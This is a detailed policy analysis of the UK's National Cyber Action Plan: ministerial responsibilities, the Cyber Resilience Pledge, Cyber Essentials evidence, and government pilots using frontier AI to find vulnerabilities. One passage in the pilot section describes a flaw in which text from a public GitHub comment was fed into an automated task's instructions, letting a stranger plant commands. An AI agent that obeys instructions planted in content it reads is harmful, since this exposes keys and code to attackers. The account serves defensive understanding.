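Regular reporting helps too. The government published a Resilience Action Plan, on preparing for crises of all kinds, in July 2025, and reported a year later on how it was carrying out that plan (UK Government, 2026). Ministers have not said whether they will publish a similar report on the National Cyber Action Plan.

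In his lecture, Horne said he wants organisations to see cyber security as a contest with an opponent who keeps improving, rather than as a risk they can bring under control. When executives ask when they will be done investing, he said, the answer is "never", according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026). That is sensible advice to a company, but it points to a difficulty with deadlines, because it would be hard to hold anyone to a plan with no point of completion. The schedule can still set dates for particular jobs, such as replacing a number of unsupported systems or connecting a number of telecoms companies to a shared blocking service.

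Many details of the measures that ministers have already named still need to be settled in the plan. The ransom ban has no starting date. In April Jarvis described the £90 million as money for smaller businesses and for "priority areas", but the Cabinet Office's December press release mentions only small and medium-sized businesses, so it is unclear how much the priority areas will get. Commitments dated after 2029 would be less likely to be kept than earlier ones, because Britain must hold a general election by August of that year and the next government could drop them. GCHQ's five-year target for its AI defences, for example, runs to 2031.

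## Which ministers and bodies are responsible

Dan Jarvis, the Security Minister, is responsible for the plan, as both Narayan's October statement and the Cabinet Office's December press release confirm. The government gave the launch date as 9 December in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November. The Record's anonymous sources had already named the same day.

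Jarvis works from the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. According to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham's government formation*, Andy Burnham replaced all eight of the department's ministers when he took office in July, but Jarvis had already been a joint minister there from September 2025 to June 2026. Three other politicians also have large roles in cyber security.

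| Minister | Post | Part in cyber security |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Burnham | Prime Minister | Chairs the new Cabinet committee on AI |
| Dan Jarvis | Security Minister, Cabinet Office | Responsible for the plan |
| Kanishka Narayan | Minister for Artificial Intelligence, Cabinet Office | Leads the AI Taskforce and speaks for the government on AI security |
| Liz Lloyd | Junior minister in two departments: Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), and Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST) | Leads on cyber policy and takes the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill through the Lords |

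Narayan announced measures alongside the plan in October, but he is not responsible for it; his field is AI. The government published his Imperial College speech under both the Cabinet Office and DBIST.

Lloyd, who sits in the House of Lords as Baroness Lloyd of Effra, has led on cyber security since September 2025. The government had not announced her formal portfolio when Burnham reappointed her, but Whitehall sources told The Record that she would resume the cyber brief. She was the minister in charge when the government moved to weaken proposed protections for telecoms networks. Officials had drawn up the protections in response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign, and telecoms companies objected to them on grounds of cost and practicality.

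### How cyber policy changed departments

Responsibility for the government's own cyber security has moved twice in fourteen months. Starmer announced the first move, from the Cabinet Office to the science and technology department (DSIT), on 3 June 2025 (*Machinery of Government*, 2025). He wanted the cyber experts to work more closely with the Government Digital Service, which builds websites and shared systems for departments.

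In July 2026 Burnham abolished DSIT and divided its work among three departments. AI strategy and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, science went to DBIST, and telecoms, the Government Digital Service and cyber policy went to DCMS. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), does not mention cyber security. DCMS (2026) confirmed in a September newsletter to the industry that it had taken over DSIT's cyber security team, including its staff and funding.

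The Government Cyber Unit, which works on the security of the government's own systems, is now in DCMS as well. A chart prepared for MPs, DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026), appears to put it in the Digital Foundations group, under the senior official Sarah Connolly. The Government Digital Service has two separate groups with their own heads. If the chart is right, the unit and the digital service are still in the same department but no longer share a chain of command, which partly undoes the purpose of Starmer's move.

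### What each body can do

The Cabinet Office has a wide reach but few direct powers over private companies. Besides Jarvis and AISI, it houses the Government Security Group, which oversees how departments protect their buildings, staff and information. The Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, who is the country's most senior civil servant, is also based there. After a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Burnham asked her to commission a rapid review of every department's defences. He said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the intruders had used AI tools.

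The NCSC has the most technical knowledge but almost no power to compel anyone. It is the country's official technical authority on cyber security, and it coordinates the response to most nationally significant incidents, according to the Government Cyber Action Plan. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company or order it to install a patch. A company in trouble may therefore speak more openly to the NCSC than to a body that could penalise it. As part of GCHQ, the NCSC comes under the Foreign Secretary, not Jarvis or Lloyd.

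AISI, which has more than 100 technical specialists, is also an adviser. It depends on AI companies to let it test their models. On 30 November Prime Minister Burnham asked the companies to be open and offered them the institute's help with testing. He based his warning that day partly on AISI's briefing, and asked the institute to publish its letter setting out the risks. The October Budget also funded a National Agentic Security Unit, a new body to deal with AI agents that act on their own.

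Lloyd's department, DCMS, handles most of the government's dealings with business on cyber security. Its team promotes the Cyber Resilience Pledge and the Cyber Essentials certificate, supports the British cyber security industry and looks after the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The pledge is officially part of the plan, so Jarvis will launch a plan in which one of the main measures depends on officials who answer to a different minister.

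### The Government Cyber Action Plan

January's Government Cyber Action Plan, the £210 million plan for the government's own systems, acknowledged that responsibilities for cyber risk were "unclear at all levels of government", including among suppliers, and that leaders often did not know how exposed their organisations were. An estimated 28% of the government's technology was "legacy", meaning old systems that are hard to defend.

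The plan aims to give every risk an owner. It distinguishes local risks that one organisation can manage, such as a badly configured server, from government-wide risks that no organisation can manage alone, such as an attack by a hostile state or a fault in software that many departments use. The plan cites the failed 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, an accident that cost the British economy between £1.7 billion and £2.3 billion.

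The plan makes each organisation's accounting officer, the senior official who already answers for its spending, personally accountable for local cyber risks. In a department, this is the permanent secretary, its top civil servant. The accounting officer must decide how much risk is acceptable, put someone with cyber expertise on the board, and appoint a head of information security. A department must also answer for the bodies it oversees. The health department, for example, is accountable for security across the health service, although each hospital trust remains responsible for its own systems.

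A single official, the Government Technology Risk Owner, is responsible for government-wide risks, and the Government Cyber Unit manages them on the owner's behalf. The owner chairs a Technology Risk Group, which can hold accounting officers to account and pass the most serious problems up to the Civil Service Operations Board.

The plan makes the permanent secretary of DSIT the risk owner, but DSIT no longer exists. The likely successor is Susannah Storey, the permanent secretary of DCMS. Civil Service World's *DCMS perm sec Susannah Storey becomes head of digital and data profession* (2026) reported that she has already taken over another cross-government job, as head of the civil service's digital and data profession. But the UK Parliament paper's page on the government website shows no update since March, four months before the reorganisation.

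In April, Michael Brunton-Spall, a deputy director of the Government Cyber Unit, repeated the finding about unclear responsibility to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). When a member asked about foreign interference in elections, he said that his unit dealt with "the internals of government" and referred the question to the National Security Secretariat, part of the Cabinet Office.

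Naming an owner does not give that person the staff or money to act. In the January plan, the government promised "much stronger central direction". By September, Breandán Knowlton-Hung, the civil service's deputy chief information security officer and one of the officials carrying out the plan, doubted how much direction could achieve. He told a conference that a mandate "isn't the ability to make change happen" (Poireault, 2026, *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit*). The government consists of about 465 separate bodies with their own leaders, budgets and systems. In 2025 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found that one in three cyber jobs was vacant or filled by a temporary contractor.

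Knowlton-Hung wants to keep central orders for a few dangers that could harm everyone, and otherwise to offer services that public bodies will choose to use. His example is a service that scans thousands of public organisations for about a thousand kinds of weakness visible from the internet and alerts whoever can fix them. It has cut the median time to fix flaws in the set-up of web domains from about 50 days to eight, without anyone having to order the repairs. But an alert helps most when the repair is fairly simple, and the January plan leaves departments to pay for replacing legacy systems themselves.

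### The Taskforce and the Cabinet committee

Burnham has also created two groups to direct AI policy from the centre of government. Neither is officially part of the National Cyber Action Plan, and the government has not said exactly what authority either has over cyber security.

The older one is the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which dates from July. Its chair, Lord Vallance, was the government's chief scientific adviser during the Covid-19 pandemic. He reports directly to Burnham, but the Taskforce reports to Romeo and Narayan, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The Taskforce's remit in that announcement is to use AI to improve public services and economic growth. It does not mention cyber security, though AISI moved into the same office, which serves the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

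By October the Taskforce's remit seemed wider. In the statement announcing the new cyber defences, Narayan told Parliament that the Taskforce was "spearheading" the work of seizing AI's potential while making the country resilient to its risks. That suggests a role in AI-related security, but it does not show that Vallance can direct the NCSC or overrule Lloyd on cyber policy.

The Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham announced on 30 November and will chair himself, could have more authority. Cabinet committees are small groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, so this one could settle a dispute between, say, the Cabinet Office and DCMS. Its stated purpose is to make use of AI's opportunities "while managing it safely", which would probably cover attacks by AI agents. That purpose less clearly covers ordinary ransomware attacks, or the old, unpatched systems that the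 NCSC considers the main danger.

### An attack on a water company

If ransomware locks the computers at a private water company in England, the company's managers have to make the first decisions, such as which systems to disconnect and whether to run the treatment works by hand.

A company facing extortion by intruders in its systems would normally call the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and, because extortion is a crime, the police. The NCSC's experts can help work out how the intruders got in and whether they are still there, and can compare the attack with others the NCSC has seen. If the incident is nationally significant, the NCSC will usually coordinate the response across government, but the company can still reject its advice.

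Under the 2018 security rules, the company must tell the regulator within 72 hours about an attack that significantly disrupts the water supply. The regulator for these rules in England is the environment secretary, and the Drinking Water Inspectorate does the work on the minister's behalf. The Inspectorate can investigate whether the company had taken proper precautions and penalise it if not. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would shorten the deadline for reporting serious attacks to 24 hours, but Martin reported that enforcement is not expected before 2028. If the gang has stolen customers' personal data, the company may also have to tell the Information Commission, which regulates data protection.

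If a gang demands a ransom from a water company, the company's board currently decides whether to pay, as long as the gang is not under sanctions. The ban Jarvis has promised in the plan would remove that choice once it became law, because water companies run critical national infrastructure. The company would then have to rebuild its systems from any backups the gang had not destroyed.

If homes lost their water, the environment department would lead the government's response, and ministers could meet in COBR, the emergency committee that the Cabinet Office runs. Lloyd's department would have little to do during the crisis, although it is responsible for the law on reporting. The Government Cyber Unit would not normally be involved, because the company is private. If the gang had attacked a government department instead, the unit would have coordinated the response through a centre it sponsors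 jointly with the NCSC, and the department's permanent secretary would have been personally accountable for the risk.

### Overlaps and gaps

Critics of the reorganisation worry most that it separates AI from cyber security, which DSIT had handled together. In SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*, Grace Carter of the software company Elastic questioned whether policy on the two could stay coordinated, and noted that AISI and the NCSC rely on working closely together. She also pointed out that the new department's name does not include "cyber". Jake Taylor of the security company Filigran saw some logic in the move, because DCMS also deals with telecoms and other parts of the digital economy that need protecting.

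The Cabinet Office, AISI, the NCSC and DCMS issued the October press release jointly, and three of them are helping to plan the response to incidents involving AI agents. Cooperation will be harder when they disagree about money or about who should act first. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, the journalist Ball wrote that the success of spreading technology policy across government would probably depend on whether every minister took responsibility for it or none did.

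The response to the attack on DWP shows how responsibilities can overlap. The January plan made the Government Cyber Unit responsible for checking departments' defences and holding departments to account. After the attack, Burnham asked the Cabinet Secretary for a review of all departments and asked DWP to arrange another to find lessons for the rest of government. He may have wanted the authority of the centre of government behind the work, and the unit may well contribute to it, but more than one part of government is now examining the same defences.

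In January ministers told Parliament that the government would meet requirements equivalent to those the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets for essential services, but the Bill does not apply those requirements to government services. A water company that neglects its security could be fined under the Bill, whereas a government department would answer only to other civil servants. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office promised an amendment that would commit the government only to reviewing whether the rules should cover its own services.

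## The Cyber Resilience Pledge and help for businesses

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers essential and digital services, so most British businesses fall outside it. With these businesses the government relies mainly on persuasion, and its main tool is the Cyber Resilience Pledge. The pledge is officially part of the plan, like the two ransomware measures and the £90 million of support, but the government went ahead with it without waiting for the plan. Companies could sign it from April, and the government formally launched it at 10 Downing Street on 7 July 2026.

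In October 2025, while Jaguar Land Rover was still restarting its factories, ministers wrote to the heads of leading companies, including the FTSE 350 (the largest companies on the London stock market), and asked them to take three actions. The pledge formalises those actions, according to the UK government's official guidance page, *Cyber Resilience Pledge*. A company's chair or chief executive signs a declaration, which the company then publishes.

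### What a signatory promises

The first action is to make cyber security the board's responsibility. In many companies the IT department is responsible for it, and may know that a server is dangerously old but cannot approve the money to replace it. Signatories agree to implement all of the Cyber Governance Code of Practice, a government guide for directors that covers matters such as how much risk to accept and how to prepare for an incident. Every board member must also take the NCSC's training within three months, and again each year. A trained board can still decide that repairs cost too much, but its members will find it harder to claim they were unaware of the risk.

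The second is to register for Early Warning, a free NCSC service for British organisations. A company tells the NCSC which internet addresses and domain names it uses. The NCSC gathers reports of suspicious activity from public, commercial and private sources, and checks whether any involve those addresses or domains.

When security researchers take over a server that a gang used to control infected computers, the infected machines keep trying to contact it. The researchers record the address each attempt comes from. If an address belongs to a registered company, the NCSC can tell the company that something on its network is probably infected. Other alerts concern weaknesses that outsiders can see, such as a remote access service left open to the internet.

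The company still has to find and clean the machine, so an alert sent to a mailbox nobody reads is useless. The service can also only warn about activity that its sources detect. For example, an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and behaves like an employee may never connect to a monitored server.

The third action concerns suppliers. The full text is in the UK government's *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026), an information pack for companies. A signatory must find out which of its suppliers hold Cyber Essentials, the government-backed security certificate, show the results to its board, and then take a "risk-based approach" to requiring it. The board may exempt a supplier if it gets adequate assurance in some other way. The signatory does not have to hold the certificate itself, though the government encourages it to. Short summaries tend to overstate the supplier requirement.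 For example, the April press release, *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*, says signatories must require Cyber Essentials "across their supply chains".

The pack also sets deadlines, but only for some of the work.

| Time after signing | What the company must do | How officials can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Register for Early Warning | Registration records |
| 2 months | Publish the declaration and register for a tool that shows which suppliers are certified | The company's website and registration records |
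| 3 months | Have all board members take the training | Officials are to confirm it, but the pack does not say how |
| 12 months | Publish an update on progress | The company's website or annual report |
| No date set | Carry out the governance code, audit all suppliers and decide which of them need the certificate | No formal check |

The easiest tasks have the firmest deadlines. Signing up for Early Warning takes about five minutes, according to the pack, whereas auditing a supermarket chain's suppliers could take months.

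### How Cyber Essentials works

Cyber Essentials dates from 2014 and consists of five technical controls. Firewalls block unwanted connections from the internet. Secure configuration means changing default passwords and removing unneeded programs and accounts. The third control, updates, means a business must install important patches within 14 days and stop using software its maker no longer supports, unless it cuts that software off from the internet. Access control limits who has powerful accounts and how they log in. The last control is protection against malicious software.

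These controls fit the NCSC's account of how most incidents at large organisations begin. Prompt patching and careful configuration make it harder to exploit a website or a remote access service, and requiring a second proof of identity at login makes a stolen password less useful. The controls help less against a persuasive phishing message, because an employee can still be talked into approving a payment. The 14-day limit for patching may also prove too long, because AI helps attackers exploit newly patched flaws sooner.

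Cyber Essentials has two levels of certificate. *Get Cyber Essentials before someone makes you* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's guide, describes the basic one as a "verified self-assessment". The business answers a questionnaire about its systems, a senior person confirms that the answers are true, and a qualified assessor reviews them, but nobody inspects the computers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests a sample of machines to check whether the controls are in place. Both certificates last a year.

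The difference matters more once customers start to demand the certificate. A business that would lose its largest contract without it has a strong reason to overstate its security, while one that seeks it voluntarily has little reason to do so. A review of written answers will not always catch such overstatement. The pack acknowledges that for many suppliers the certificate alone will not provide enough assurance.

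Take-up of Cyber Essentials is growing from a low base. According to DCMS, organisations received a record 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, of which 46,245 were at the basic level and 15,185 at Plus. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an annual increase of 20%. A business needs the basic certificate before it can get Plus, so a business with Plus usually counts twice in the total. The basic figure is therefore a better guide to the number of organisations, though it includes schools, charities and councils as well as businesses.

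Fewer than 1% of Britain's more than five million businesses hold the certificate, but most of these are people working alone. About 1.4 million businesses have employees, and if every basic certificate had gone to one of them, about 3% would hold one. At 20% growth a year, that share would reach 10% in about six years.

### Who has signed

In April Liz Lloyd wrote to the heads of more than 180 leading businesses, asking them to sign the pledge before its formal launch. By 7 July it had just over 60 signatories. They included Marks & Spencer, Nationwide, ITV, Vodafone, Microsoft UK and Deloitte, according to *Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories* (Muncaster, 2026).

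Even if Lloyd had written to all those signatories, only about a third of the invited companies would have accepted. The true share was lower, because the pledge is open to organisations of any size and some signatories were small firms that weren't among the country's leading businesses. The Record noted that the signatories included not only Aviva and the London Stock Exchange Group but also small security consultancies, such as Nexor and Grey Zone Services, whose products closely match the pledge's requirements. These consultancies have a commercial reason to support the pledge, so their signatures show little about whether other industries are willing to do so.

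The government had more success with companies that depend on it for work. It invited its 39 strategic suppliers, the large contractors that do the most business with the state, to sign the pledge, and 20 had done so by the launch.

Among the companies hit by the best-known attacks of 2025, only Marks & Spencer signed the pledge at its launch. SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026) listed the Co-op, Harrods and Jaguar Land Rover as notable absentees. It also noted that Capita, an outsourcing company, had signed after significant data breaches and a substantial fine. Capita may have learned from the breaches or may just want easy publicity, and the pledge offers few ways to tell which.

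Harrods soon joined the pledge. It was added on 20 July, the same day as Tesco, according to the change log of the official list, the UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026). Whitbread, Serco and Harbour Energy also signed that summer. The Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover are not among the additions logged up to 21 August. Judging by their names, most of the organisations that joined in those weeks were IT and security firms, many of them very small.

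The total had passed 140 by mid-September and 230 by 3 November, the latest count. That is more than the number of companies Lloyd wrote to, but it includes volunteers as well as invited companies, so most of those she invited may not have agreed. A better measure of success would be how many suppliers the signatories have in total, and how many of those suppliers now have to be certified. A two-person consultancy that signs may add no certified businesses, while fifty large companies that each required the certificate from 500 different suppliers would add 25,000, more than half as many as there are today.

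### Whether the certificate prevents attacks

The government makes two numerical claims for Cyber Essentials, and both are weaker than they look.

The information pack says organisations that require the certificate from third parties see "up to an 80% reduction in incidents". The pack links this claim to the story of one wealth manager, St James's Place, and its network of partner businesses. One company's record over time cannot show how much of the reduction came from the certificate and how much from other changes made in the same years, such as new software or better training. "Up to" also means that 80% is the best result, not the usual one. And St James's Place required Cyber Essentials Plus, which includes hands-on tests, while the pledge mentions only Cyber Essentials, which is self-assessed and might reduce incidents much less.

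The other claim is that organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. The UK government's official overview, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, gives this figure without explaining which groups were compared. The figure is also at least two years old, since DSIT was using it in November 2024, before the AI-assisted attacks that ministers now worry about.

A gap that large probably reflects some real protection, but it may have other causes too. Businesses that choose to get certified are likely to be more careful in general, and might have had fewer incidents anyway. Insurance may also distort the comparison. Muncaster notes that certified businesses with a turnover below £20 million are entitled to free cyber liability insurance. If the 92% figure includes those policies, it covers many small firms that are seldom seriously attacked, or that forget they are insured and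 never claim. A fairer study would compare certified and uncertified businesses of the same size and industry, with similar policies.

The same overview says the scheme helps protect against "almost all cyber threats". The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* makes a narrower claim, referring only to the most common threats from the internet. That claim is well founded, because the five controls block methods that criminals are known to use, and the NCSC's casework this autumn suggests that even attackers with AI mostly depend on those methods. There is good reason to think the controls work, but it is much less certain how much the certificate adds for a business that would have done some of the work anyway.

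### What £90 million can buy

In April the government said it would spend the £90 million over three years through existing schemes run by DSIT and the NCSC. It is still unclear whether small and medium-sized businesses will get all of it.

If all the money were divided equally among the roughly five million small and medium-sized businesses and paid in equal yearly amounts, each would get £6 a year. Leaving out people who work alone, the remaining 1.4 million businesses would each get about £21 a year. Neither sum would pay for an hour of a consultant's time.

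But the average is a poor guide to what the money can do, because some services cost little more when more people use them. For example, once the NCSC has collected the data for Early Warning, checking another company's addresses against it is cheap. The government can also concentrate the money on fewer businesses. £30 million a year would pay for at least 60,000 basic certificates at full price, which is more than all organisations now obtain.

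The government has begun to subsidise Cyber Essentials certificates on a much smaller scale. On 3 November Lloyd announced a 75% discount for micro, small and medium-sized businesses, in DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). They pay £80 to £125 plus VAT, depending on size, which implies a full price of £320 to £500. The discount applies to a first certification, according to EconoTimes' *UK Offers Eligible Smaller Businesses 75% Off Cyber Essentials* (2026). Ministers have not named the discount as a measure in the plan, so for now it counts as a separate announcement.

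*UK SMEs offered 75% discount on Cyber Essentials certification* (Chapman, 2026) reports that the discount is backed by a £2.4 million fund. Since the state pays £240 to £375 of each certificate, the fund would cover between 6,400 and 10,000 businesses if none of it went on administration. That would add noticeably to the 46,000 or so basic certificates issued each year, but would reach only a tiny share of small businesses. A separate grant of up to £7 million will pay the whole fee for suppliers that pledge signatories nominate, and some of these suppliers will also get a free adviser. It is unclear whether either sum comes out of the £90 million.

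The fee seldom stops a business from getting certified. DCMS puts the average cost of a significant attack at £195,000, so even the full £320 would be worth paying if certification prevented one such attack a year among every 600 businesses. The average loss for a very small firm is presumably lower, so certification would have to prevent more attacks to justify the fee. Preparing for certification costs more than the fee, since a business may need to replace old computers or find somebody who understands the questionnaire. In SC Media UK's *Cyber Resilience Pledge*, Tracey Hannan-Jones of the consultancy UBDS Digital says many heads of small firms know they should do something but not where to start or how much is proportionate. An adviser may help them more than a discount would. Any business can already get a free half-hour session with one, which is enough to identify the problems but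 probably not to fix them.

Lloyd's announcement also addressed flaws in purchased software, which a business cannot fix by getting certified. A small business can install patches on time, but it has no influence over how many flaws the software contains. Fourteen more organisations, including Thales, Fortinet and Capgemini, have agreed to act as Software Security Ambassadors and promote a code of practice, also voluntary, for software makers.

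Private companies are also offering help. On 26 November BT announced Cyber Prepared UK, a training programme for small businesses supported by Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Anthropic and others. *BT teams up with tech industry big hitters in UK cyber resilience* (Kelly, 2026) reports that courses will start in early 2027, with simulated attacks as well as lessons, and that BT has committed to more than 100,000 hours of training by the end of 2028, enough to give 25,000 people half a day each. BT says the programme supports the government's aims, but it is a commercial initiative and not officially part of the plan. Several of the companies behind it sell security products to the businesses they will be training.

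### A promise without a penalty

The usual objection to the pledge is that a company can sign it, get the publicity and do little. According to the information pack, there is "no formal assurance mechanism". Officials can check whether a company has registered for Early Warning and the supplier tool, and they may remove one that has not. They have no comparable way to check whether a board has carried out the governance code or exempted nearly all its suppliers. Signatories promise only to explain why if they do not meet a commitment.

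The government's answer is partly that the actions are worth taking anyway. At the launch, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, called them "practical, achievable and proven to make a difference" (UKTN, 2026). "Practical" is fair, but the published evidence on Cyber Essentials does not fully support "proven". A voluntary scheme also needs no Act of Parliament, so it could start within months of the October letter and can change quickly. The government intends to review the three actions after a year in case the threat has changed. It also hopes companies will want to look safer than their competitors.

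A better argument is that the pledge is voluntary for the companies that sign it but may not be for their suppliers. Hannan-Jones warns small suppliers that the certificate may soon become a "commercial prerequisite". A customer who can refuse to renew a contract is a more immediate threat to a small firm than a regulator that may never visit. The NCSC has published a playbook that shows large companies how to sort suppliers by risk, make certification a minimum requirement, and write it into new contracts and renewals. The government already requires most of its own suppliers to meet the standard, according to ACCA's *NCSC cybersecurity update* (2025).

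The pledge works only if signatories use their power over suppliers, but it lets each board decide how far to go. A retailer that depends on a single supplier for a vital part will hesitate to drop that supplier for lacking a certificate. The companies that signed at the launch must publish their first progress reports by July 2027. If those reports give the number of certified suppliers before and after, they will show whether the pledge is working. But the pack requires only "tangible steps", so a company could comply with a paragraph about training.

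Some observers expect regulation to follow the pledge. In RUSI's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* (2026), a commentator describes a familiar sequence in British cyber policy: consultation, a code of practice, a voluntary pledge and finally regulation. On this view, ministers have "almost given the private sector enough rope to hang itself with", because a poor response would justify a law. To cover retailers and carmakers, such a law would have to go well beyond the Bill now in the House of Lords, because these companies provide neither essential nor digital services as the Bill defines them.

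## Using AI to find and repair weaknesses in government and essential services

The pledge leaves companies to secure their own systems. The government can do more with its own, and this year it began using frontier AI to find vulnerabilities in them before attackers do. October's Budget then set aside £130 million for two programmes that reach beyond government. One will look for weaknesses across the economy, and the other will use AI agents to detect and block attacks. Ministers announced this work separately from the plan and have not said that any of it belongs there, so only the plan's published text can confirm whether it does.

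| Programme | Job | Where | Money | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI hardening programme | Find and fix flaws | Government systems | No figure given on 12 October | Unconfirmed |
| NERV Centre | Find flaws | Critical national infrastructure and the wider economy | £70 million | Unconfirmed |
| Cyber Shield | Detect and block attacks at first, find and fix flaws later | Government and critical national infrastructure at first | £60 million for the first phase | Unconfirmed |

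### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

An AI model can look for flaws by reading a system's source code (the instructions its programmers wrote) or by scanning the running system from outside, as an intruder would. Reading the code can uncover mistakes deep inside a program. Scanning shows which parts of the system outsiders can currently reach, such as a forgotten login page, and doesn't require the source code.

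Suppose an AI model scans the code of an online benefits service and finds that a number in the web address determines whose file is shown. Anyone who changed the number might be able to read a stranger's file. But another part of the program may check the user's identity first, or the department may have switched the page off years ago. To keep engineers from wasting time on false alarms, a person or a second model has to trace the path from the internet to the suspected flaw, and ideally try the attack on a copy of the system.

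The team then ranks the confirmed flaws, since it can't fix them all at once. A flaw that lets any stranger run commands on a public server comes before one that requires an administrator's password. A programmer or a model writes the fix, a colleague reviews it, and the team tests whether the service still works with it before somebody installs it.

AI has shortened the search for flaws far more than the work of fixing them. In *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, Witts (2026) reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June that the government was using frontier models to find flaws that would once have taken "weeks or months" to discover. Installing a fix can still take as long as before. A department that wrote its own software may manage it the same day, but one that bought the software has to wait for the supplier. A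 hospital may also have to wait until it can safely turn the system off.

Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* lists several risks from the agency's guidance, including leaked information, excessive permissions and access to live systems. An organisation that sends private code to a model on another company's servers may reveal its own weaknesses, so the NCSC advises checking which country's laws apply to those servers. It also recommends starting with whatever is visible from the internet and having both AI and people verify the results.

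### The first pilot

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, gives the fullest account of how this works in practice. The centre, a partnership between the NCSC and what was then the science and technology department, ran the first pilot for a month with nine government organisations. Teams met in person once a week to search government code, with help from AISI and NCSC specialists.

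The pilot teams searched only code that the government had already published. Departments publish new source code by default and check it thoroughly beforehand, so the teams could send it to AI companies with little further review and start the pilot quickly. The results may not be typical, because private code may not have had the same scrutiny and could contain more flaws.

The centre gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. One team set up a chain of six AI agents, each of which challenged the previous one's conclusions. One agent lowered its rating of a flaw after finding that a backup mechanism was in place. A member of the team still checked every line and dealt with the false alarms.

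Another team began with ordinary scanning programs, which look for known patterns such as passwords left in code. A model then read the code, using the scan results as leads, and checked whether several flaws could be combined into one attack, since two minor mistakes can together let an intruder in. Another department turned an audit of hundreds of services into five sets of reusable instructions for Anthropic's Claude, so that different staff could repeat the search in the same way.

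Those instructions are the only clue to which models the teams used. The case study mentions Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as reasons for running the pilot, but doesn't say that the teams used them. The centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how teams divided the work. With a good design, many frontier and near-frontier models scanned code about equally well.

The teams reported 407 findings. The critical ones could have let an intruder bypass a login, see data or run programs on government machines. Departments fixed all the critical ones, and the centre saw no evidence that attackers had exploited any of the 407. The AI companies charged £13,000, or about £32 per finding. This excludes the wages of the people who checked the findings and made the repairs, which probably cost far more.

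One critical flaw was in an automated process on GitHub, the website where the government publishes much of its code. People can comment on proposed changes to the code, and for one important digital service a comment could start an automated task. The task copied text from the comment into its own instructions, so a stranger could write a command in a comment and the machine would run it. GitHub's usual safeguards against unknown contributors did not prevent this, because they applied to proposed changes and not to comments. An attacker might have stolen the keys that the process used and then tampered with the service's code.

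The danger came from how the parts of this process fitted together, so a person reading any one part might have seen nothing wrong. The centre says the models could trace flaws across service boundaries, which traditional scanners cannot do.

The centre did not publish a false alarm rate, a breakdown of the 407 findings by severity, or the time departments took to fix them. It said agents found possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and that poorly planned searches wasted money on unimportant targets and overloaded security teams. Departments already knew about some of the 407 findings and had other protections in place, so fewer than 407 were new.

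### What 1,352 vulnerabilities means

The centre planned a second pilot with more departments, more models and private government code. Officials have published much less about it than about the first. Martin reported that the NCSC's annual review describes Project DROMOS, a four-week pilot that officials later extended to live government systems. The first pilot also lasted a month, so DROMOS is probably the name for the whole effort. Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, uses the name for the work in all 18 departments.

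By 12 October the two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across those departments, an average of about 2.5 per repository and 75 per department. If the total includes all 407 findings from the first pilot, the second added 945.

The averages are a poor measure of how secure government software is. A repository can hold a short script or an entire tax service, and a few repositories could account for most of the flaws. It is also unclear whether 548 is the number of repositories the teams searched or only the number in which they found flaws. If it counts only those with flaws, the teams might have searched thousands of others and found none.

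The total also doesn't separate serious flaws from trivial ones. In its press release that day, the Cabinet Office called them "potential" vulnerabilities, which suggests that not every one would have let an attacker in. "Addressed" could mean that a department corrected the code, shut down the service or decided that existing protections were enough.

Later that month, Narayan told the BBC that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector, according to Stan (2026) in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*. If those are among the 1,352, a little over a third of the total was new to the government. Somebody would already have recorded the rest, but in many cases not fixed them. Repairing those is worthwhile too, but it needs staff time more than a better way of searching.

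The largest gap in the evidence is how many flaws the models missed. Officials could estimate this by planting known mistakes in copies of the code and counting how many the models found, but they have not published such a test. Searching the government's own code also cannot reveal much about the commercial software departments buy or the government's many old systems.

### The extension announced on 12 October

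The Cabinet Office says the "urgent extension" that Narayan announced should reduce risk in the short term and help the public sector adopt these tools for the long term. In his written statement, Narayan said the government would keep working with departments on weaknesses in the "highest risk systems". That is a better target than public code, since the most dangerous systems are often private. He gave no budget, deadline or number of systems.

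Nearly two months later, at the start of December, iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026) and Chapman still reported the programme's total as more than 1,300 flaws in 18 departments.

The case study describes the programme's first pilot as a way of putting the Government Cyber Action Plan into practice. The National Cyber Action Plan may still mention the programme as an example for businesses to copy.

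### The £70 million NERV Centre

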